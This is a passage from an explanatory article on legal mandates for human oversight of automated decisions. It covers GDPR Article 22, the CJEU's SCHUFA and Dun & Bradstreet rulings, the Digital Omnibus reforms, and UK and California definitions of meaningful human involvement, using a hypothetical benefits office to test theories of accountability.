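# Legal requirements for human oversight of automated decisions, and whether they secure accountability

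## Automated decisions, their overseers and the meaning of accountability

Many laws allow software to make or shape serious decisions about people only if a person takes part in the decision, supervises it, or can review it. Such a requirement is an oversight mandate. The two best-known examples come from the European Union. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty will apply to systems for public benefits from 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act's timetable. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that call for human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

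Supporters of laws requiring human oversight expect an overseer to keep somebody answerable for what the software does. Sceptics say the overseer mostly gives an organisation somebody to blame. The disagreement is hard to settle while "automated", "overseer" and "accountable" each have several meanings, so it helps to define them using a single case.

### A benefits office

In a hypothetical public benefits office, software proposes 1,000 decisions a week to start, cut, stop or reclaim payments. One caseworker approves each proposal before it takes effect. If the caseworker did nothing else in a forty-hour week, each proposal would get 2.4 minutes. One week the software matches a claimant with somebody else's earnings record and proposes to stop her housing support. The caseworker approves the proposal, and the claimant falls behind with her rent.

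Formally, this software is decision support. It produces a recommendation, and a person with the power to refuse it makes the decision. In a fully automated decision, the software calculates that the claimant earns too much and the payment stops without anyone reviewing it. The program could be identical in both cases. The office could make its decisions fully automated by removing the caseworker, or almost fully automated by giving the caseworker 1,000 files and a target for clearing them. Much of the argument over Article 22 is about whether the law should still treat a decision made under that workload as a human one.

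The distinction matters less under the AI Act, whose definition of an AI system covers software that generates recommendations as well as software that generates decisions. The European Commission's worked examples for public benefits class as high-risk both a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit and a system that decides a social benefits claim by itself. In these examples, the classification depends on how far the output bears on eligibility. The high-risk rules do not apply to a tool that summarises medical reports, provided the case handler must still review the relevant information in the reports. They do apply to a chatbot that answers the case handler's legal questions about a particular claimant, even though the case handler remains responsible for the final decision. The benefits office's software proposes the payment itself,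 so it is clearly high-risk.

The company that developed and sells the software is the provider. The office, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer. Article 3 of the AI Act defines both terms, and an office that built its own system and put it into service under its own name would be both. The office is also the controller under the GDPR because it decides why and how to process claimants' personal data. The claimant is the affected person. The caseworker is an overseer, a natural person whom the office has told to review the system's outputs. They hold none of the other positions, and they use the software under the office's authority rather than their own.

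### In the loop and on the loop

A caseworker who must approve every payment is "in the loop". If the office changed its procedure so that all proposals took effect at noon on Friday unless the caseworker stopped them, the caseworker would be "on the loop", able to step in but not necessary to any one decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains the difference in terms of cause. A human in the loop works as a gate, because no output takes effect without them, while a human on the loop works as a switch, which can divert a process that otherwise runs by itself. On this account, a compulsory sign-off is a gate no matter how routine it has become. The caseworker who must sign off is therefore among the causes of all 1,000 decisions, including any they approved unread. Under the Friday procedure, they would be a cause only of the decisions they altered.

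Requiring human approval does not necessarily provide much of a check. Baum and Laux count someone as a human overseer only if that person is systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene, which excludes a person who clicks "approve" without judgment. They also see a conflict in having the same person do the work and oversee it. The caseworker helps get payments out and is also supposed to watch that process with some critical distance.

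Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" more loosely, for any individual involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, whether or not that individual can achieve anything. They chose this definition because lawmakers so often insert people into these processes without making sure they can succeed. They also call it misleading, because focusing on the person nearest the decision hides everyone else who shaped it. In the benefits office, those people include the engineers who wrote the matching rule and the manager who set the caseload.

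### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower meaning that much of the research on algorithms has since adopted. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

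The claimant might complain to an ombudsman, an official who investigates grievances against public bodies. If the ombudsman makes the office's director explain why the payment stopped, asks how often the software confuses one person's records with another's, and publishes a finding against the office, that is accountability in Bovens's sense. Posting the software's error rate on a website would not be accountability, because openness alone does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. Consulting claimants' groups before buying the software would not be either, because consultation comes before the conduct and involves no judgement of it. A ministry that orders the office to switch the software off exercises control rather than accountability, because it directs the office's conduct without anyone having to explain it.

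Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences, and some would require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, which in his view separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He prefers the milder word "consequences" so as not to exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anybody but still secure redress. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on large language models, adopts his relation and adds the standards of judgement as a separate element. This matters for a caseworker, who can follow the procedure and still get a claimant's entitlement wrong, meeting one standard and failing another on the same file.

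It can also be unclear who should answer for a decision. Many people contribute to an organisation's policies and decisions, and an outsider often cannot tell who contributed what, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the whole organisation as a single actor, so that it need not trace individual contributions. It can call the director to answer for everyone below. It can hold any member of the organisation answerable for the whole, though Bovens doubts that this fits modern ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each individual by what they personally contributed, which he considers morally the most adequate approach. An oversight mandate seems to favour individual judgement, because it can link a named person to every decision. But Bovens considers individual judgement fair because it looks at actual contribution instead of formal position, and making someone's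 approval compulsory guarantees only that they hold the formal position.

### Cause, liability and blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that moral responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality. An older version of the entry starts with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction among role responsibility, causal responsibility, liability and the capacity to be responsible at all. The claimant's loss of housing support shows how widely these kinds of responsibility can diverge.

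The most important cause may be a rule, written by the provider's engineers, that matches people by surname and date of birth. A court could hold the office liable and order it to compensate her. People may blame the caseworker, whose initials are on the file. The person who has to explain what happened to the ombudsman could be a director who started the job a month afterwards.

Blame has conditions that the other three lack. According to the encyclopedia, most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. A caseworker who never saw the underlying earnings record therefore has a reasonable excuse. But someone can owe an explanation without being at fault. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a strict form of this idea, arguing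 that people who set AI agents to work must answer for the results regardless of fault because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The office is in a similar position because it chose the software and the caseload. It could tell the ombudsman that it did nothing wrong, but that would not be a reason to refuse to answer questions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same separation to a reviewer who approves three hundred proposals a day, 50% more than the caseworker. It argues that these approvals do not transfer accountability to the reviewer, because oversight is a control that the deployer must put in place, while accountability under Article 5(2) of the GDPR stays with the organisation. A reviewer without the authority or information to prevent a failure becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who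 takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The book offers this as a proposition rather than settled law, noting that no court has yet divided responsibility between the principal of an AI agent and the person who reviewed the agent's work.

### What the human is there to do

Legislators who require a human to be involved in automated decisions seldom specify what that person should do. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that legislators might have in mind, some admirable and some less so, and one person can fill several at once. The table applies their list to the caseworker.

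| Role | What it would mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catching the wrong earnings match, allowing for circumstances the software cannot register, or noticing that errors fall on one group |
| Resilience | Halting the run, or paying people by hand, when the software breaks down |
| Justificatory | Giving the claimant reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Making sure that a fellow human has dealt with her case |
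| Accountability | Bearing the liability or censure for the decision |
| Stand-in | Serving as proof that the office has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slowing the process down |
| Warm body | Keeping a human job in existence |
| Interface | Entering claims and translating the software's output into ordinary language |

A caseworker needs different things for each of these jobs. To correct errors, they must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, they must understand how the software reached it but need not be able to change it. To absorb liability, Crootof and colleagues write, "perhaps their mere powerless presence is enough". An office can therefore succeed at one job while failing at another. For example, a caseworker who understands the software's reasoning but cannot reject its proposals could explain mistakes but not prevent them. One who corrected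 bad proposals without recording reasons would improve accuracy but leave the claimant with no explanation to contest.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is real. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and, if they did not respond, to begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. Because this was not an experiment, the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and the reviewers may not account for the whole improvement. Even if they do, they only roughly halved the error rate, leaving it at a level no benefits office could defend. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

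People can also accept a decision that is inaccurate. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, and infer that adding a human could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the human's explanations are accurate. However, the source of the data affected people's views in that research far more than who or what made the decision. An office could still gain some trust from the caseworker's presence, even if the caseworker did not increase the number of correct payments.

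The accountability role is the most exposed to this kind of slippage. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human might legitimately bear responsibility if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision", but a human who lacks all four can be blamed just as easily.

### A test for accountability

A useful test has to tell these two humans apart, and Bovens's definition by itself does not. If the office sends the caseworker before a disciplinary panel, there is an actor, a forum, questions, a judgement and a possible dismissal, and every element of his relation is present even if the caseworker could have done nothing. The missing conditions have to come from the literature on moral responsibility. Put together, a person or body anchors accountability for a decision only if:

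1. an outsider can trace the decision to them;
2. they could have changed it;
3. they knew enough to judge it;
4. they must answer for it to someone with power over them.

Tracing depends largely on records. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's model to algorithmic systems, points out that any form of record-keeping can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. An approval log does this only in part, because it records when the caseworker clicked but not what they had in front of them or whether they looked at it. Caseworkers also need more than a button to be able to change a decision. If they must justify every refusal in writing but no approvals, their freedom to refuse is mostly nominal.

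It is hard to say when the control and the knowledge have to exist. If only the moment of approval counts, the test leaves out managers, who never see individual files. Baum, Kiener and colleagues give a reason to look earlier, since anyone who could have taken precautions had a chance to change the outcome. On that view, the office meets the second condition because it chooses the software, caseload and checks. The third condition, knowledge, is harder to meet. An office that never audits its software may not know that the software mixes up earnings records, and would then fail this condition through its own neglect. That failure does not excuse the office, but it means that nobody who knew enough was in charge, which is a defect in the arrangement and possibly a serious one. A court may still find the office liable, and the ombudsman may still demand an explanation.

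The test can also produce several anchors for one decision, or none. The caseworker in the example is easy to trace and answers to a manager. But the caseworker has 2.4 minutes per file and may see only the software's summary, so the second and third conditions are in doubt. The office issues the decision in its own name, can redesign the whole process, and answers to courts and the ombudsman. It is weakest on knowledge, which depends on how much it has tried to find out. The provider probably knows the matching rule better than anyone and could rewrite it. However, it may have to answer only to the office that bought the software, under a contract the claimant has never seen.

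## Article 22 of the GDPR: the restriction on solely automated decisions

Article 22 restricts decisions that organisations make without a human in the loop, but it doesn't require them to include one. This gives an organisation a reason to add a person simply to escape the restriction. The benefits office might employ its caseworker for this purpose. How much real work the caseworker has to do depends on the meaning of "solely". The rest of the article determines which organisation owes duties to the claimant and what explanation she can demand.

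### From French data law to the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of that law barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people a right to know and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them. The EU's highest court was still defining that right in 2025.

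Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive turned the idea into a rule for the whole EU. In 1990, while the directive was under negotiation, the European Commission wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose this influence when a powerful institution judges them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that human decision-makers may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, because it looks objective and beyond dispute, and abdicate their responsibility.

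The directive did much less about this later worry. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing, and a decision by an official who looks at a file and then defers to the computer at least arguably falls outside that description. The Commission had foreseen in 1992 that caseworkers might defer in this way, but the legislators adopted a rule aimed mostly at decisions made without a caseworker.

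Article 15 of the directive also applied only to processing meant to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Software that stops a payment because it has confused two people's earnings records arguably doesn't evaluate any such characteristic. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, removed this limit. Its Article 22 covers automated processing in general, including profiling (using personal data to assess or predict things about someone). The legislators also added explicit consent as a ground for automated decisions, a right to human intervention, a right to contest the outcome and a limit on the use of sensitive data. The directive had mentioned only arrangements for people to put their point of view.

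### What the restriction covers

Article 22(1) gives a person the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right therefore applies only if there is a decision, no human was meaningfully involved in it, and its effects are serious enough.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, part of the explanatory preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has since considered the much less obvious case of social media feeds. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that showing a user particular content through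 a recommender system could be a decision under Article 22, notably where the consequences for the person could be serious.

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, advised in 2017 that a decision counts as "solely" automated unless human involvement is meaningful. Approving every score without considering it does not take a decision outside Article 22, so the benefits office cannot rely on the caseworker's initials alone.

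The seriousness of the effect is easier to establish in the claimant's case. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example, so stopping her housing support clearly qualifies. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define, but they matter a great deal in the private sector, where nobody has a legal right to a loan or a job interview.

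### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A benefits office can realistically rely only on legal authorisation, because it has no contract with the claimant and her consent would mean little when the office asking for it also controls her rent money. A lender or an employer is more likely to rely on the contract exception, which is why the word "necessary" in that exception has attracted so much lobbying and argument.

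Article 22(3) requires an organisation that relies on contract or consent to offer at least human intervention, an opportunity for the person to express their view, and a way to contest the decision. These minimums do not apply to decisions authorised by law, for which the legislature chooses the safeguards. The text of the article therefore gives a customer of an online lender a firmer right to human intervention than someone whose government has stopped their benefits under such a law. Recital 71 includes human intervention among the safeguards that should accompany any permitted automated decision, including one authorised by law, but recitals only help to interpret the law and do not create obligations by themselves.

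Unlike the caseworker, the human reviewer in Article 22(3) becomes involved after the decision, and only if the affected person asks. Suppose the office fully automated its 1,000 weekly decisions and the software wrongly stopped fifty payments. If five of those claimants complained, the reviewer would have time to examine their earnings records properly, but nobody would look at the other forty-five. Reviewing decisions only on request can make each review much better but leave most errors uncorrected, especially if the people affected are ill, busy or unaware that software was involved.

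Article 22(4) adds a stricter condition for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. An organisation may base an automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest grounded in law, and it needs suitable safeguards in either case. An office that automated disability payments would have to meet this condition and also qualify for an exception under Article 22(2).

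### A right to invoke or a prohibition

Lawyers long disagreed about what the "right not to be subject" to a decision requires. If it is a right that the person must invoke, the office can let its software stop payments as long as nobody objects. If it is a prohibition, the office needs one of the exceptions before it switches the system on, and a regulator can act without a complaint.

The wording of Article 22 gives some support to the view that it applies only if the person invokes it. The article is worded as a "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, immediately after the right to object, which a person must exercise. The EU adopted a directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice on the same day in 2016 as the GDPR. Article 11 of that directive tells member states to make similar decisions "prohibited" unless a law authorises them, so the legislators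 could evidently have written Article 22 as an explicit prohibition.

The exceptions, however, suggest that Article 22(1) is a prohibition rather than a right to object. It would be odd to require explicit consent if an organisation could go ahead whenever the person stayed silent. A right to object would also be difficult to use in practice, since people cannot object to automation that they do not know about. The Working Party read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in its 2017 guidelines.

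The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since taken the same view. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if the affected person has not invoked it. This reading is much better for accountability because it protects the claimant even if she never finds out why her payment stopped, and it requires the office to identify an exception.

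It also suits regulators who want to examine a whole industry. The EDPB has chosen automated decision-making in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. Rejected applicants are unlikely to bring many of these cases themselves, because rejection letters rarely explain how the employer decided.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

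SCHUFA is a German credit information agency. It compares a person's data with the records of people with similar characteristics, calculates the probability that they will meet their payment commitments, and sells this score to lenders and other businesses. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused credit to a person whom the Court calls OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide access to the data and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the lending decisions.

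OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse. The commissioner declined to act, and OQ sued the state. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision within Article 22.

SCHUFA had a reasonable argument that producing a credit score was not a decision under Article 22, since it does not itself refuse anyone a loan. On the conventional view, the score is preparation and the lender makes the decision, perhaps through a clerk who signs the refusal. If the clerk's involvement meant that the lender's decision was not solely automated, Article 22 would apply to neither company.

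According to an analysis on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), two elements of Article 22(1) were not really in dispute. Refusing credit is the kind of decision that the article covers, and SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. The Court had to decide whether a score could be a decision when another company acted on it. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It also relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders' practice, in which a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court held that where the lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

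The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that the Court was also worried about a gap in protection, which could arise when two companies divided the work. OQ wanted to know the logic behind the score, but the lender did not have it. SCHUFA did, but would have had no duty to explain it under the rules on automated decisions if it had not made such a decision itself.

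The ruling moves the duty from the lender's clerk to the scoring company. Before it, OQ would naturally have turned to the clerk who signed the refusal, who could say little more than that the score was too low. The clerk meets the first of the four conditions for anchoring accountability, because OQ can trace the refusal to them, but mostly fails the knowledge condition. SCHUFA wrote the method and can change it. Where lenders draw strongly on its scores, SCHUFA now needs an exception under Article 22(2), must provide the safeguards that go with it, and must explain its logic to the person concerned, even if a clerk at another company signs the refusal.

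This arrangement has weaknesses. SCHUFA's legal position depends on what its clients do, and it may not know how they use the score. One lender might reject everyone below a cut-off while another weighs the same score against income and savings, and only the first would bring SCHUFA within Article 22. Control is also split between the companies, since only SCHUFA's staff can correct a wrong score and only the lender's staff, perhaps including the clerk, can grant the loan. OQ might therefore need a human at each company to get a satisfactory result.

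National law could also weaken the ruling, since a member state can authorise automated decisions under Article 22(2). The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to assess whether the German provision on credit scoring was a valid authorisation, but it set limits. The case note *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* notes that a national rule must not pre-empt the balancing of interests that the GDPR requires. The German parliament therefore cannot declare that a credit agency's interests always outweigh those of the person it scores.

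The SCHUFA ruling would not normally make the provider of the benefits software responsible in the same way, because the office is the controller. The position would be different if a separate tax agency matched the earnings records and sent the office a flag marked "not entitled" that caseworkers almost always followed, because that flag would closely resemble a SCHUFA score. Applying the reasoning within a single office, to its own software and its own caseworker, goes a step further, because the ruling dealt with two organisations and a gap between them. Still, the caseworker can fairly be said to "draw strongly" on the software's proposals.

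### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the explanation owed

Making the scoring company accountable is of limited use if it can get by with vague explanations. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and companies had good commercial reasons to interpret this narrowly. The CJEU considered how much they must disclose in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025.

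A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked for an explanation, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide one. Years of litigation followed over whether the company had done so and whether it could protect its method as a trade secret.

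The Court held that the person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step would not be enough, because most people could not use either to understand what had happened to them. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

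A company that invokes trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this guidance on 28 May 2025, when it ordered a credit agency to provide compliant information within four weeks.

To give this type of explanation, the benefits office would have to tell the claimant that it had found earnings above the limit, that it had attributed them to her by matching a surname and date of birth, and that her support would have continued without them. She could see the mistake immediately. A caseworker who saw only "over income limit, stop payment" would not have had the same chance to notice it.

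However, the duty in Article 15(1)(h) is tied to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. If the office can show that the caseworker was meaningfully involved, the claimant has a much less secure right under the GDPR to an explanation of the software's logic. Adding a human could therefore leave her with less explanation than full automation would. Article 86 of the AI Act should partly fill this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the role that many high-risk systems played in decisions about them. But the GDPR still gives an office that would rather not explain its method another reason to keep a person approving the decisions.

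### The Digital Omnibus

Article 22 may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its version of Article 22 removed the individual's right from the opening words and provided that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the existing exceptions applied. Logically, this still rules out everything else, but it is worded as a conditional permission rather than a restriction with exceptions. The new wording reopened an argument that the SCHUFA judgment had largely settled.

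The proposed change to the contract exception was more substantial. Under the Working Party's guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if the organisation could achieve the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. A lender with enough staff to review its applications would struggle to pass this test. The Commission wanted the exception to apply even if a person could have made the decision. The decision itself would still have to be necessary for the contract, but this requirement would exclude very little, because nearly every lender needs to decide whether a borrower can repay.

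The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they objected to a narrower definition of personal data. Because the GDPR applies only to personal data, a narrower definition would mean that Article 22 covers fewer automated decisions.

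Governments were also uneasy about the proposal. The Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, circulated its first compromise draft on 20 February 2026. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. A milder amendment returned in April. According to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), several delegations had demanded a text that preserved both the prohibition with its limited exceptions and the "right not to be subject" to an automated decision. The three exceptions would remain as they are in the GDPR, and the Commission's point about contracts would move to recital 38.

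Recital 38 is still important because, although a recital cannot override the article it accompanies, courts use recitals to interpret uncertain words, as the CJEU did with recital 71 in SCHUFA. In the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), recital 38 provides that a controller may take a decision by solely automated means even though a human could also have taken it. A lender defending its automated refusals would certainly cite this on the meaning of "necessary". Under the same recital, a controller should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This covers only the choice between automated methods, so it does not help an applicant who would prefer a loan officer.

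The May draft also keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision where an organisation relies on contract or consent. The change would therefore mostly affect when a human is involved. More lenders and employers could lawfully automate the original decision and involve a person only when someone complained. Little would change for a benefits office, because it relies on legislation rather than the contract exception.

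The governments took several more months to agree. They had expected to settle their position in June, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech industry association, reports that the item came off the agenda after a group led by Germany asked for more time. Ambassadors considered another compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a 179-page negotiating mandate on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Public discussion of the mandate has concentrated on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. The governments negotiated for five months after the May draft, so its wording on automated decisions may differ from that of the final mandate.

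Even with this mandate, the Council can begin negotiations with the European Parliament only after Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. A joint draft report by Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees, published in June 2026, largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 continues to apply, along with the CJEU's reading of it as a prohibition.

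## When human involvement counts as meaningful

Under Article 22, meaningful human involvement works as a threshold. If a caseworker at a benefits office does just enough to meet it, the office is exempt from the restriction, the safeguards and the duty to explain, and a more careful review would not change its obligations. All three still apply if the caseworker's involvement falls even slightly short.

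Organisations therefore have an incentive to add the cheapest reviewer whose involvement might count as meaningful. An article in the National Law Review describes a "human involvement" exception in California's version of the rule that lets companies avoid "burdensome compliance activities".

An organisation can also describe its software as only supporting decisions. Only 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that the figure is low because humans remain involved. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives reason to doubt this, because most employers believed that their recruitment tools only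 supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones.

### Decisions made in stages

Human involvement is easiest to judge when one program makes one proposal and one person considers it. Many organisations instead chain several steps together, and *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) shows how much this complicates Article 22.

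Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, software ranks them, and a manager spends an hour on each of the top fifty. The employer can truthfully claim fifty hours of human review, but none of it went to the other 950 applicants. Binns and Veale call this selective automation, where a process has adequate human input in general but some of the people who go through it receive a fully automated outcome. The software can also rule out outcomes before the manager is involved, since even a manager with full authority over hiring cannot hire someone whose application never reached them.

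It is then hard to say whether the decision is the ranking, the cut-off at fifty or the job offer. A lawyer who looks only at the job offer will find that a human was involved. It is also unclear how serious the effect is. The ranking ended one applicant's chances and helped another's, and Binns and Veale ask whether the law should consider every effect a step could have or only its effect on the person complaining. The SCHUFA judgment later settled part of this for credit scores.

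The ICO found selective automation among the employers it examined. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review every score. But the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button for each one. In the same recruitment round, the manager may have been meaningfully involved in choosing among the green candidates. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals in which 37 per cent automated rejections entirely.

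### The European test and two newer definitions

The Working Party's 2017 guidelines on Article 22 require oversight of the decision to be more than a token gesture. The person overseeing it needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set a similar standard for anyone who reviews a decision at the affected person's request. That reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", a requirement the ICO quotes. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* uses "human involvement" for taking part in the decision and "human intervention" for this later review.

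The weakest part of the European test is the requirement that reviewers consider all the data. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, objected that reviewers cannot always do this with machine learning systems, and that doing so would not prove that their involvement was meaningful. A caseworker could scroll through 300 inputs to a fraud score without learning why the score was high. The group wanted the system itself to be interpretable and open to audit.

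The UK and California have since written their own definitions into law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". California's privacy agency, the CPPA, issued the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The regulations list what a human reviewer must do for a decision to fall outside them.

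| | EU guidelines | UK Act and the ICO's draft guidance | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice on Article 22, from 2017 | Act in force since 5 February 2026; guidance still a draft | In force since 1 January 2026; duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 |
| Power | Authority and competence to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change it on the basis of the reviewer's own analysis |
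| Understanding | Part of competence | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output |
| Material | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| If the human's part falls short | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed with safeguards, restricted for sensitive data | Allowed with notice, a right to opt out (with exceptions) and access to an explanation |

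None of them sets a minimum time per case.

The UK Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and it allows a minister to specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not count. The word's effect is clearer by comparison with the Act's separate rule for the intelligence services, which omits it. Under that rule, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If a caseworker approved 1,000 files without reading them, those decisions would not count as entirely automated, because the caseworker had an opportunity to reject them.

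Most of the detail for everyone else comes from the ICO's draft guidance from March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. Under the draft, the human must meet the criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. They must act before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. The organisation should keep a record of how the human was involved.

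The ICO's draft may leave another way around the rules. Under the draft, a system makes no decision when it only applies a rule that a human set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A benefits office could argue that "stop the payment if earnings exceed the limit" is such a rule, and that applying it therefore falls outside the rules on automated decisions even if no caseworker is involved. The ICO's welfare example does not settle the point because it involves profiling. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the ICO's view that designing a system is not meaningful involvement, since in both cases a human exercises judgement only before the claimant's file exists.

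The threshold matters less in the UK than it did. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British benefits office that did not use sensitive data could now generally automate its decisions without relying on an exception, provided it told claimants, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and gave them access to a human on request. Counting a nominal caseworker as meaningful involvement would only free the office from those safeguards, whereas in Germany it could determine whether the system was lawful.

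California first proposed a much wider rule than it adopted. The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would have included most tools that organisations call decision support. The final version covers only decisions made without human involvement, as the regulations define it. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency explains that it wanted to simplify compliance and align with other jurisdictions, and that it may revisit the definition. The regulations govern businesses, so a public benefits office would be outside them in any case. A private lender could also stay outside them while its staff relied heavily on a score, provided the staff understood the score, analysed it together with the other relevant information and had the power to depart from it.

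### The Uber and Ola rulings

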